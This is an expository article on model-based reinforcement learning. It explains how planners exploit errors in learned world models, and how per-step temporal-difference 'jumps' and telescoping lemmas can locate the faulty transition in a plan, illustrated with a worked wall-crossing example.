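# Finding the faulty transition in a plan from jumps in its predicted return

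## Plans, learned models and predicted returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, learn to make a series of decisions to obtain reward. Some of these agents plan before acting. They use a model of their surroundings to predict the results of possible courses of action, then carry out the best one. Often the model is learned and contains mistakes. One such mistake can make a plan look excellent, and the agent that follows it gets less reward than predicted. To repair the plan or the model, an engineer has to know which step the mistake is in.

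### States, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the terms that most work on planning uses. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ. For a robot arm, the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints and of the objects around it. The agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a numerical reward rₜ and moves to the next state sₜ₊₁. The state, action, reward and next state together make one transition. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. A plan is only a fixed list of actions for the next h steps, where h is the planning horizon.

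The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The value function V(s) is the average return an agent gets if it starts in state s and follows a given policy.

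A planner has to stop looking ahead somewhere, and what happens after the last step may matter a great deal. Most of the best current methods therefore learn a value function to stand in for everything beyond the horizon, as *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes. This stand-in is the terminal value. With hats for predicted quantities, a plan's predicted return is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁ + γʰV(ŝₕ).

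Many robot planners use a cost instead of a return, such as the distance between the predicted final state and a picture of the goal. A low cost then corresponds to a high return.

### Where the predictions come from

A learned model, or world model, predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to fit one. When there are only a few states, the probability of a next state can be estimated as the fraction of recorded cases in which it followed that state and action. In larger problems, a neural network replaces these counts and is trained to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. To evaluate a plan, the planner applies the model to the current state and first action, then to the predicted state and second action, and so on, producing an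 imagined rollout. Carrying out the same actions in the environment gives a real rollout. The return gap is the predicted return minus the return obtained in the real rollout.

Small errors grow when a model's predictions are fed back into it. The simulation lemma, a classical result, bounds the resulting error in value. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε for every state and action (adding up the absolute differences), its rewards are exact, and no reward exceeds R. Then the value of any policy under the model differs from its true value by at most γεR / (2(1 − γ)²). This bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, so a tenfold longer horizon allows about a hundredfold larger error. Errors in the predicted rewards contribute only in proportion to the horizon, because a wrong reward affects one term of the sum, while a wrong state affects all the predictions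 after it.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the lemma requires the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure. Training instead controls the average error on the recorded data, and planners are not limited to actions that resemble that data.

### How planners search

The simplest planner, random shooting, draws action sequences at random, runs each through the model and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples sequences from a Gaussian distribution, refits the distribution to the few with the highest predicted returns and samples again. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, examined a typical version for robot tasks. It draws 300 samples in each of 30 rounds and refits to the best 10, so a single plan takes 9,000 evaluations. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Murphy describes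 as a version of CEM, starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. Gradient-based planners instead compute how the predicted return changes with each action and adjust the actions to increase it. Any of these planners can run in a loop in which the agent executes the start of the plan, observes its current state and plans again.

Diffusion planners generate a whole trajectory together instead of rolling it out step by step. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* with a system called Diffuser. It treats a trajectory as a table with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action, and learns to remove noise from such tables. To plan, it starts from noise and denoises the whole table in stages. A second network predicts the return of the partly denoised trajectory and guides every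 stage toward trajectories that look both feasible and rewarding, as *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) describes. With this guidance, the planner samples a trajectory x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(J(x)), where p is the denoising model's own distribution and J is the predicted return (*Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion*, 2025). Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that drawing trajectories without guidance and then selecting among them can work better.

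Planning as inference means assuming that the agent has succeeded and working out which trajectories are then probable. By Bayes' rule, which *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2023) applies to robot motion, p(trajectory | success) is proportional to p(success | trajectory) × p(trajectory). If the probability of success rises exponentially with total reward, this has the same form as guided diffusion. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes that soft version from conditioning on a definite event, such as reaching the goal. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different computations, and that the earlier ones suit only environments with little randomness. Conditioning on success can also make lucky events look more probable than they are.

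### Why search favours overrated plans

Whatever the method, the planner evaluates many candidate plans and favours those with high predicted returns. A predicted return is the true return plus an error, so a plan can rank highest because its true return is high or because its error is positive.

Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and each predicted return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so a planner that picks that plan will get 0.85 less than predicted on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis and showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased.

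The shortfall grows with the number of candidates. Jia and colleagues show that if N candidates are about equally good in reality and have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), which is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. The formula is only a guide for CEM, which draws its later candidates based on earlier scores.

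As the search widens, the error grows slowly and the plans also get better. If true returns vary across candidates with standard deviation u, and both they and the errors are normally distributed, then on average a share σ²/(σ² + u²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is error, however many candidates there are. This assumes that σ is constant, but a learned model is accurate near its training data and less so elsewhere. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that implausible actions push the model away from those data and produce errors that a planner can exploit. The true return also usually has a ceiling, because a robot can do no better than finish the task, while the error has none. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, conclude that accuracy on average does not establish accuracy on the trajectories a planner selects. In their example, where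 a robot has to push a T-shaped block into place, CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's demonstration, and its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured how the effect grew during planning. They stopped a gradient-based planner for a simulated maze after 0, 10, 30 and 90 optimisation steps and executed the plans from 720 saved simulator states. The executed error, a measure of distance from the current subgoal, was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4 respectively, so nearly all the real improvement came in the first ten steps. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two rose from 8.6 to 16.7. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that in other settings longer planning makes the plan outright worse.

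Liu and colleagues had the same model rank eight recorded action sequences. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the executed results, and it picked the best sequence 27% of the time, against 12.5% for chance. When it ranked eight plans from the planner's own search, the correlation was −0.03 and it picked the best one 12% of the time. A good test score on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about the plan the planner selects.

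Not every failed plan has this cause, though. Jia and colleagues checked failures by scoring a known solution with the planner's own cost. On the block-pushing task, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than anything CEM had tried in 29 of 34 failures, so the search had missed a better plan that the model would have scored correctly. A search four times as large raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the result was the opposite. In all 68 cases where the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost exceeded the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks there, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference that chance could explain.

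A gap between predicted and received return can also arise without a faulty transition. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares each executed plan's predicted return, including the terminal value, with the discounted return received. Every planner overestimated the return by about 2, and a planner that combines gradients with sampling did not exploit the model noticeably more than sampling alone. The paper attributes the overestimate to how it trained its value function, which favors high estimates by design. Better next-state predictions would not remove this kind of error.

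### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Could a sufficiently good model avoid the problem? Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that the answer is essentially no when the planner has a large set of policies to choose from. Their definition concerns rankings. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

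J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A model is safe in this sense if it keeps the returns in the right order, even if every predicted return is wrong. Small errors can still make it fail if they change that order.

The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning that the set has some policy around which all sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities stay in the set. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or unless the model or the environment gives all policies the same value. The theorem still applies if the set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to nearly deterministic policies, because both of these sets also contain an open set.

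The idea of the proof is to compare, at each policy, the direction of change that raises J fastest with the direction that raises Ĵ fastest. If the two directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises Ĵ while lowering J, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If the directions agree at every policy, the rankings of policies by J and Ĵ are identical.

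The theorem shows only that a reversal exists. The reversal may be as small as a millionth, and a particular planner may never encounter it. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. The theorem does not apply to a planner that compares a few hundred fixed action sequences, because that set of choices is finite, although Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no simple condition that would ensure safety there.

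For practical use they relax the definition. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses two policies and the difference exceeds ε on both sides. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth for any state and action, that is, the largest amount of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Then no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

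H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

They call this the safe horizon, and the bound is tight. A rougher rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in any transition, then at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10, the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the formula rules out only reversals larger than about 50. A model that most engineers would call accurate could then rank two policies in the wrong order by about half the largest possible return.

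### What the total leaves out

The return gap and the rankings describe whole plans or whole policies, but an error occurs at a particular point in a plan. When Liu and colleagues translated the planner's subgoals back into maze coordinates, 2.34% of the subgoals in failed runs lay inside walls, compared with 0.89% in successful runs. The planner minimised a single number, the predicted cost, which did not show where the route had gone through a wall.

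A faulty transition is a predicted transition that the environment would not produce and that adds to the return gap. The false gain is the part of the predicted return that comes from model error. Two plans can both have a predicted return of 10. In one, each of ten steps earns 1. In the other, the first nine steps earn nothing and the tenth earns 10, because the model predicts that a gripper closes on an object it could not have reached. The total does not show which step made the plan look good.

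## Dividing the predicted return among the steps

In the gripper example, an engineer could find the mistake by looking at the ten predicted rewards, because the reward of 10 comes at the step where the prediction is wrong. Often the reward comes later than the error. A model might predict that a robot passes through a locked door at step 3, while the reward for reaching the far end of the building comes at step 50. To trace the error to step 3, the engineer needs to know how much each step raised the expected future reward, as well as the reward predicted for the step itself.

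### The jump identity

Take any function V that assigns a number to each state, as a guess at the return still to come from there. This number is the state's baseline value. The jump at time t is the predicted reward plus the discounted baseline value after the step, minus the baseline value before it:

dₜ = r̂ₜ + γV(ŝₜ₊₁) − V(ŝₜ).

A jump of zero means that the step went as the baseline value suggested. A large positive jump means that the outlook suddenly improved.

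To relate the jumps to the predicted return, multiply each one by γᵗ and add them up over the h steps of the plan. The baseline values then form a chain of differences, γV(ŝ₁) − V(s₀), then γ²V(ŝ₂) − γV(ŝ₁), and so on, in which everything cancels except the first value and the last. The result is

d₀ + γd₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹dₕ₋₁ = [r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁ + γʰV(ŝₕ)] − V(s₀).

The expression in brackets is the plan's predicted return, with V as the terminal value. The discounted jumps therefore add up to the predicted return minus V(s₀), however inaccurate V is. Researchers who train agents call dₜ the temporal-difference residual. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) derived the same sum in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* while developing a method for estimating which actions turned out better than expected.

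If the task ends with the plan, the last state has a baseline value of 0. If the planner just stops looking ahead, the last state's value stays in the total, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes for training episodes that are cut off midway. A planner may also use a terminal value U that differs from the baseline V. The total then contains an extra term, γʰ(U(ŝₕ) − V(ŝₕ)), which doesn't belong to any transition. An inflated terminal value, like the one behind the offline planners' excess of about 2, would appear in this term if V were accurate.

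### A plan that walks through a wall

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and another 20 when it reaches a goal, with γ = 1. The goal is five steps straight ahead, behind a wall that is missing from the learned model. The plan is to walk straight ahead five times. In the imagined rollout, the agent passes through the wall at step 3 and reaches the goal at step 5, for a predicted return of 20 − 5 = 15.

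The real route leads through a door and takes 12 steps, so the best return the agent can get is 8. The plan's first two steps lead away from the door, and after them the real route takes 14 steps. An agent that follows the plan walks into the wall at step 3, stays there for the last two steps and earns −5. The return gap is 20.

If V is 0 everywhere, the jumps are the predicted rewards: −1, −1, −1, −1 and +19. The largest jump is at step 5, where the model correctly predicts that an agent one step from the goal reaches it. Some methods use only rewards. In *Events, Not Pixels* (2026), a study of video-game models, a detector computes the reward from each pair of consecutive frames, so correcting one pair changes only that step's contribution to the return.

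Other baselines divide the total differently. The model's optimal value is the best return possible from a given state according to the learned model. The best real value is the best return possible from that state in the environment. The remaining-plan value is the return the agent would really earn by following the rest of the plan from that state without replanning. The table gives all three values for the states of the imagined rollout, where s₂ is just in front of the wall and s₃ is just behind it.

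| Baseline value | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's optimal value | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Best real value | 8 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Remaining-plan value | −5 | −4 | −3 | 18 | 19 | 0 |

These values give the following jumps.

| Baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +19 | 15 |
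| Model's optimal value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best real value | −2 | −2 | +11 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Remaining-plan value | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If a plan is optimal under a deterministic model and the jumps are computed with that model's optimal value, every jump is zero, so the jumps don't reveal the fault. This is because the value of each state equals the reward for the best action plus the value of the state it leads to. If the model omits the wall, the baseline already includes the gain from walking through it. Schulman and colleagues give a more general result: if V is the value function of the agent's own policy and each reward is replaced by its jump, that policy's value in the new problem is zero at every state.

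With the best real value as the baseline, step 3 has a jump of +11, and the jumps sum to 7, which is the predicted return of 15 minus the 8 that the agent could really get. In a deterministic environment, no real transition has a positive jump against this baseline, because the value of a state already assumes the best action there. If the baseline is exact, the +11 therefore proves that step 3 contains an error, even before the plan is executed. The model predicted the two steps with jumps of −2 correctly, but they are bad choices because each reduces the return by 1 and moves the agent one step farther from the goal.

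A bad action can also hide part of an error. If the agent tried step 3, it would receive −1 and still be in front of the wall, where the best real value is 6, so the step is really worth −1 + 6 = 5. In the model, the step is worth −1 + 18 = 17. The false gain is therefore 12, but the jump is only 11 because walking into a wall wastes a step. A bad enough action could reduce the jump to zero and hide the fault completely.

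The figure of 12 is the shortfall for an agent that bumps into the wall at step 3 and then takes the best route. It needs 3 + 14 = 17 steps and earns 3, which is 12 less than predicted. An agent that follows the plan to the end earns −5, which is 20 less than predicted. Because how much a faulty transition lowers the return depends on what the agent does afterwards, an engineer should pick the baseline that matches how the agent will behave. For a plan that the agent carries out without observing the state, this is the remaining-plan value, which assigns the whole gap of 20 to step 3 and nothing to the other steps. This value depends on the number of actions left as well as the state, but the derivation above also holds with a different V at each time step.

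Training software often records a smoothed version of the jumps. In Schulman and colleagues' method, each step's score is its own jump plus γλ times the next step's score, where λ is between 0 and 1. The scores equal the jumps only when λ = 0. With λ = 0.95 and the remaining-plan value, the scores in the wall example would be about 18, 19, 20, 0 and 0, so the two harmless steps before the wall would look almost as suspicious as the step through it.

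### Comparing the model with the environment exactly

The remaining-plan value puts the whole gap on the faulty step for a reason that does not depend on walls. Let s′ be the state that the environment would produce if the agent took the planned action in the imagined state ŝₜ. In a deterministic environment, the remaining-plan value of ŝₜ is then the real reward rₜ plus γ times the remaining-plan value of s′. Putting this into the definition of the jump gives

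dₜ = (r̂ₜ − rₜ) + γ[V(ŝₜ₊₁) − V(s′)].

The jump is the error in the predicted reward plus the discounted difference in value between the state the model predicted and the state the environment would have produced. If the model is right about a step, the jump at that step is zero. At step 3 of the example, the rewards agree and the difference in value is 18 − (−2) = 20, because an agent stuck at the wall with two actions left will lose 2 more.

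Two published results extend this to policies and to environments with chance events. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, a different group from the survey's authors, call theirs the telescoping lemma. Let Wⱼ be the expected return when the first j transitions follow the real dynamics and all later ones follow the learned model. W₀ is the return that the model predicts, and as j grows, Wⱼ approaches the real return. The difference between the two is therefore the sum of the small changes from each Wⱼ to the next. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ have the same first j transitions and both continue in the learned model, so they differ only in one transition. With V̂ for the policy's value under the learned model, this gives

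predicted return − real return = Σⱼ γʲ⁺¹ E[V̂(ŝ′) − V̂(s′)].

The expectation E is over the state the agent really reaches at step j and the action it takes there. From that state, the model predicts the next state ŝ′, and the environment produces the next state s′. The formula has no term for reward errors because Luo and colleagues assume the reward function is known.

In the wall example, W₀, W₁ and W₂ are all 15. For W₃, the agent walks into the wall in the real environment, and the model predicts that the remaining two actions take it through the wall but not to the goal. W₃ is therefore −5, and W₄ and W₅ are also −5. The only change is a drop of 20 at step 3.

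Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove an equality that runs in the opposite order, with the learned model first and the environment afterwards. For a fixed number of steps without discounting, their layer-wise simulation lemma amounts to

predicted return − real return = Σₜ E[(r̂ₜ − rₜ) + V(ŝ′) − V(s′)],

where the states come from imagined rollouts and V is the policy's real value. These are the remaining-plan jumps again, averaged over chance. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the lemma for any two models, so that exchanging the model and the environment in their formula turns one version into the other.

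Both versions give the same total, but they can place the fault at different steps. Suppose a second wall, also missing from the model, stands between s₃ and s₄. The executed plan still earns −5, so the gap is still 20. The lemma of Luo and colleagues assigns all of it to step 3, because an agent actually stuck at the first wall can no longer reach the goal in time, even if the remaining steps follow the model. Foster and Rakhlin's version assigns all of it to step 4. An agent placed between the two walls would still fail, so the whole gain comes from passing the second.

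Neither answer is wrong, because adding either wall to the model would bring this plan's predicted return down to −5. But the other wall would still be missing when the planner made its next plan. Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order of switching steps between model and environment, would give each wall 10. An engineer who uses only one order should look for further faults after repairing the first.

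The two versions also need different data. The version with real states needs only one execution of the plan. The engineer records the states, starts the learned model from each one with the remaining actions, and looks for the point where the predicted total drops. The version with imagined states needs a simulator that can start from any state the model has predicted. A plan of h steps takes h(h + 1)/2 simulator steps, which is 15 in the wall example and 1,275 for 50 steps. If the environment is random, it takes several times as many. This version can examine a plan before any robot carries it out, but many learned models represent states as lists of numbers that no simulator can read.

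In both equalities, the size of an error is a difference in value, regardless of how far the predicted state is from the real one. At step 3 the model is wrong by a single step's length, which would hardly stand out in a list of prediction errors. Luo and colleagues add that distances depend on how the state is described. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the distance by a hundred, but the difference in value stays the same under any one-to-one change of description.

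### Bounds on the total

Much of the theory on model error consists of upper bounds, which limit how large the return gap can be without dividing it among the steps. They often start from one of the equalities above and discard information. Modhe and colleagues, for example, started from an equality that needs whole trajectories. They wanted to train a model on individual transitions, so they replaced the sum of the errors with the sum of their absolute values. If a model wrongly adds 20 to the return at one step and wrongly subtracts 15 at another, the real gap is 5 but the bound is 35.

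The simulation lemma bounds the error in value by replacing every error with the largest possible one. Let ε_T be the largest total difference in next-state probabilities and ε_R the largest error in the reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out a flaw in the lemma's standard proof. It allows the model to put a further ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place at every step, so after enough steps more than all of it is in the wrong place. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This leads to the bound

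1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

At γ = 0.99, if the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the old bound is 99 and the new one is about 50. At 2%, the old bound is 198 and the new one is about 66. The old bound is uninformative at 2% because no value can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr also show that the bound is tight, using an example that reaches it exactly. The example has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives none. Because the bound treats model and environment alike, we can let the model predict that the agent will stay in the rewarding state forever, while in the environment it has a 1% chance of leaving for good at each step. At γ = 0.99, the predicted value is 100 and the real value is about 50. In this worst case, a small error repeats at every step, so there is no single faulty transition to find. The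 wall-crossing model, by contrast, is wrong at only one state and action, but all the probability there is in the wrong place. This gives ε_T its maximum value of 2, and the bound then allows almost any error.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound with separate terms for the dynamics and the reward, which they describe as error attribution. An engineer can use it to see which of the two models may need more data, but not which step of a plan is wrong. The bound held in all 525 of their numerical tests. In the median test it was about 65 times the actual gap, though in a few cases it was almost exact. It also assumes that nearby states stay close together after a step, which walls can prevent. If two agents stand one step apart on either side of a wall and both try to walk towards the goal, the wall stops one of them and they end up two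 steps apart. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the return error for models of networks and finds the usual growth with the square of the horizon, but its bound does not locate the faulty step either.

### Where a baseline comes from in practice

The exact baselines in the wall example required full knowledge of the environment. The best real value is especially hard to obtain because it depends on actions the agent may never have tried. If the route through the door took 24 steps instead of 12, the executed plan would look the same, but the jump at step 3 would be 23 instead of 11. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for an agent's shortfall, which it divides into a part the planner would incur even with a perfect model and a part due to the model. This division can differ between environments that look identical over any number of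 executed episodes, even when the learned model is exact on everything the agent did. Only experiments with untried actions would reveal the correct division. The remaining-plan value avoids this problem because it depends only on the planned actions.

Without a simulator or a test run, an engineer has to use an estimate. If the estimated baseline is too high by e(s) in state s, the jump changes by

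γe(ŝₜ₊₁) − e(ŝₜ).

A baseline error distorts the jumps mainly when it changes from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99, a baseline that is 50 too high in every state lowers each jump by only 0.5. But if a single state's value is 10 too high, the jump into it is about 10 too high and the jump out of it is 10 too low. A sharp rise followed by an equal fall may therefore indicate a bad baseline value or a bad transition. If s₁ were overvalued by 10, the best-real-value jumps in the example would be +8, −12, +11, 0 and 0. The error at s₁ cancels in the sum, which is still 7 − 0, so checking the total would not catch it.

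The most convenient estimate is the value network, or critic, that many agents already have. Its usefulness depends on how it was trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Dreamer, an agent whose critic learns from imagined trajectories. Such a critic approximates the return that the model predicts, so it reproduces the model's errors. If the imagined trajectories regularly pass through the wall, training raises the value in front of the wall until the jump disappears.

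Critics that learn from real transitions do not have this defect, but their estimates can still be far off. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared average returns over 100 episodes with the critic's estimates in TD-MPC2, a widely used agent that combines a learned model, a planner and a critic. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple simulated hopper, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two humanoid tasks. If the critic overestimated every value by 231%, an ordinary step that has a reward of −1 and raises the true value by 1 would have a jump of +2.3 instead of 0.

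Lin and colleagues trace the error to a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the agent's actions and so determines what data it collects, while the critic estimates the value of a separate, simpler policy. The agent seldom visits the states the simpler policy would reach, so errors there remain uncorrected. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) adds that the simpler policy is usually weaker than the planner. So even if the value estimate and the model were both perfect, there would be positive jumps at steps where the planner acts better than that policy would have.

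Critics can also underestimate returns. *Dream-MPC* used the strong policy of BMPC, the agent from *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, to test critics on a simulated running dog. BMPC's own critic slightly overestimated the returns. The critic of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner greatly underestimated them and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. If a critic also gives nearly the same value to every state, the jumps are close to the plain rewards, and in the wall example they would point to step 5.

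A critic also goes out of date. Modhe and colleagues found that value-based measures of model error worked poorly when the model changed many times between critic updates, and much better when they refitted the critic at intervals. Training the model and the critic together creates another problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if a model learns only to predict values, nothing keeps it accurate once the policy has moved away from the one it was trained on. Small jumps on familiar data are therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate on a new plan.

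Other baselines come from outside the agent. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in the LeHome Challenge, uses a network that predicts at each moment whether the attempt will succeed, and computes jumps from the changes in its prediction. At the end of each recorded attempt, it replaces the prediction with the true outcome and uses that to compute the last jump. This isn't possible for an imagined rollout, which has no true outcome. Sequence networks that predict a plan's return after each step can also supply jumps, as the differences between successive predictions. Simple rules of thumb are risky because they can share the model's error. In the wall example, the straight-line distance to the goal ignores the wall, as the model does, so it gives exactly the model's optimal value and all the jumps are zero.

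Whatever its source, an estimated baseline is likely to be least accurate at the state just after a faulty transition. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied agents that learn partly from imagined transitions. They argue that a model can produce states the agent rarely or never reaches, so the values of those states are more or less arbitrary. In an environment built to test this, agents that learned from the values of imagined states failed when the model was imperfect, while an agent that used only the values of real states did not. The same pattern appeared on three standard benchmarks.

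An arbitrary value there can move the jump away from the faulty step. Suppose the critic has never seen the spot behind the wall and gives it a value of 7 instead of 18. If it gives every other state its best real value, the jump at step 3 falls from 11 to 0 and the jump at step 4 rises from 0 to 11. If the critic also undervalues s₄ by 11, the jump moves to step 5. An engineer who finds a large jump therefore has reason to check the steps just before it as well.

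## Whether a jump is an earned reward, good luck or an error

A positive jump proves an error if the environment is deterministic and the baseline is exactly the best value achievable in the real environment, as in the wall example. Engineers seldom have a deterministic environment or such a baseline. When the environment is partly random, or the baseline is the value of an ordinary policy, correct predictions also produce positive jumps, so a large jump alone doesn't prove a fault.

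### Five sources of the same jump

Suppose an agent is in a state with a baseline value of 2, γ = 1, and the next step of the imagined rollout has a jump of +8. Any of the following could have caused the jump.

| Source of the jump | What the planner predicts | What the same action really gives |
|---|---|---|
| Earned reward | A next state worth 10 | A next state worth 10 |
| Good luck | A next state worth 10 | A state worth 10 one time in five, otherwise a state worth 0 |
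| Wrong transition | A next state worth 10 | A next state worth 2 |
| Wrong reward | A reward of 8 and a next state worth 2 | No reward and a next state worth 2 |
| Inflated terminal value | A plan that ends in a state valued at 10 | The same state, worth 2 |

The agent reliably gets the return the plan predicts only in the first case. In the second case it sometimes gets that return, but the action is worth 2 on average, which is no better than the baseline.

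The first four sources can be separated exactly. Let V be the real value of some reference policy. Let E_real be the average over the next states that the environment produces, and E_model the average over those that the model predicts. Adding and subtracting the same terms in the definition of the jump gives

dₜ = [rₜ + γE_real V(s′) − V(ŝₜ)] + γ[V(ŝₜ₊₁) − E_model V(s′)] + γ[E_model V(s′) − E_real V(s′)] + [r̂ₜ − rₜ].

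The four brackets are the gain from choosing this action, the luck of the model's draw, the transition error and the reward error. An inflated terminal value appears as the extra term at the end of the plan.

What counts as luck depends on the model. If a deterministic model predicts that a coin always lands heads, it doesn't sample an outcome, so the luck term is zero and the whole excess appears as a transition error.

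### Skill and luck

The first two brackets follow the way Pan and Schölkopf (2024) divide the return in *Skill or Luck?*. The paper starts with an example of two people who each pick lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars, but both choices had the same expected value, so the winner's choice does not explain the prize.

To make this general, Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next state using the environment's probabilities. Let Aₜ be the amount by which the agent's action raises the expected return above the policy's average, and let Bₜ be the amount by which nature's pick raises the value of the next state above its average. The return G of any real trajectory is then

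G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ(Aₜ + γBₜ).

The A terms measure skill and the B terms measure luck. Luck averages to zero over many tries and is always zero in a deterministic environment.

Measuring luck requires the probabilities of next states that did not occur. Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate network to estimate them and tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Correcting for luck made no difference in the deterministic games. In the random ones, agents that corrected for both luck and skill did best, followed by agents that corrected only for skill and then agents with neither correction. A weakness for finding faults is that the network learns the probabilities from recorded transitions, so it is likely to be unreliable at the same unfamiliar steps as the learned model.

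### What conditioning on success does

Luck is a particular problem for planners that assume success and infer which trajectory led to it. Let h(s) be the model's probability of success from state s. By Bayes' rule,

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) / E[h(s′)],

where E averages over the next states that the model predicts for s and a. The numerator contains h(s′) because the chance of success depends only on the state the agent has reached. The denominator is the chance of success before the next state is known. Taking logarithms gives

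log [p(s′ | s, a, success) / p(s′ | s, a)] = log h(s′) − log E[h(s′)].

The left side measures how much conditioning has distorted the transition. The right side is the jump in log h, measured from the logarithm of h's expected value, so the distortion is greatest where the chance of success rises most unexpectedly.

Conditioning changes the log-probabilities of actions in the same way, by log E[h(s′)] − log h(s). The two changes add up to log h(s′) − log h(s), which is an ordinary jump with log h as the baseline and no reward. Over a whole successful plan, these jumps sum to −log h(s₀). If the model gives a 5% chance of success at the start, conditioning makes every successful trajectory 20 times as probable, and the trajectories differ only in how that factor is divided among their steps.

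Suppose that success depends on a single step. A robot has to get through a door, and the model gives a probability of 0.05 that the door opens when the robot pushes it. Success is certain if the door opens and impossible if it stays shut, so E[h(s′)] is 0.05. Conditioned on success, the probability that the door opens is 0.05 × 1 / 0.05 = 1. Conditioning raises this probability by a factor of 20, or about 3 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the door opens at the first push in every plan the planner generates.

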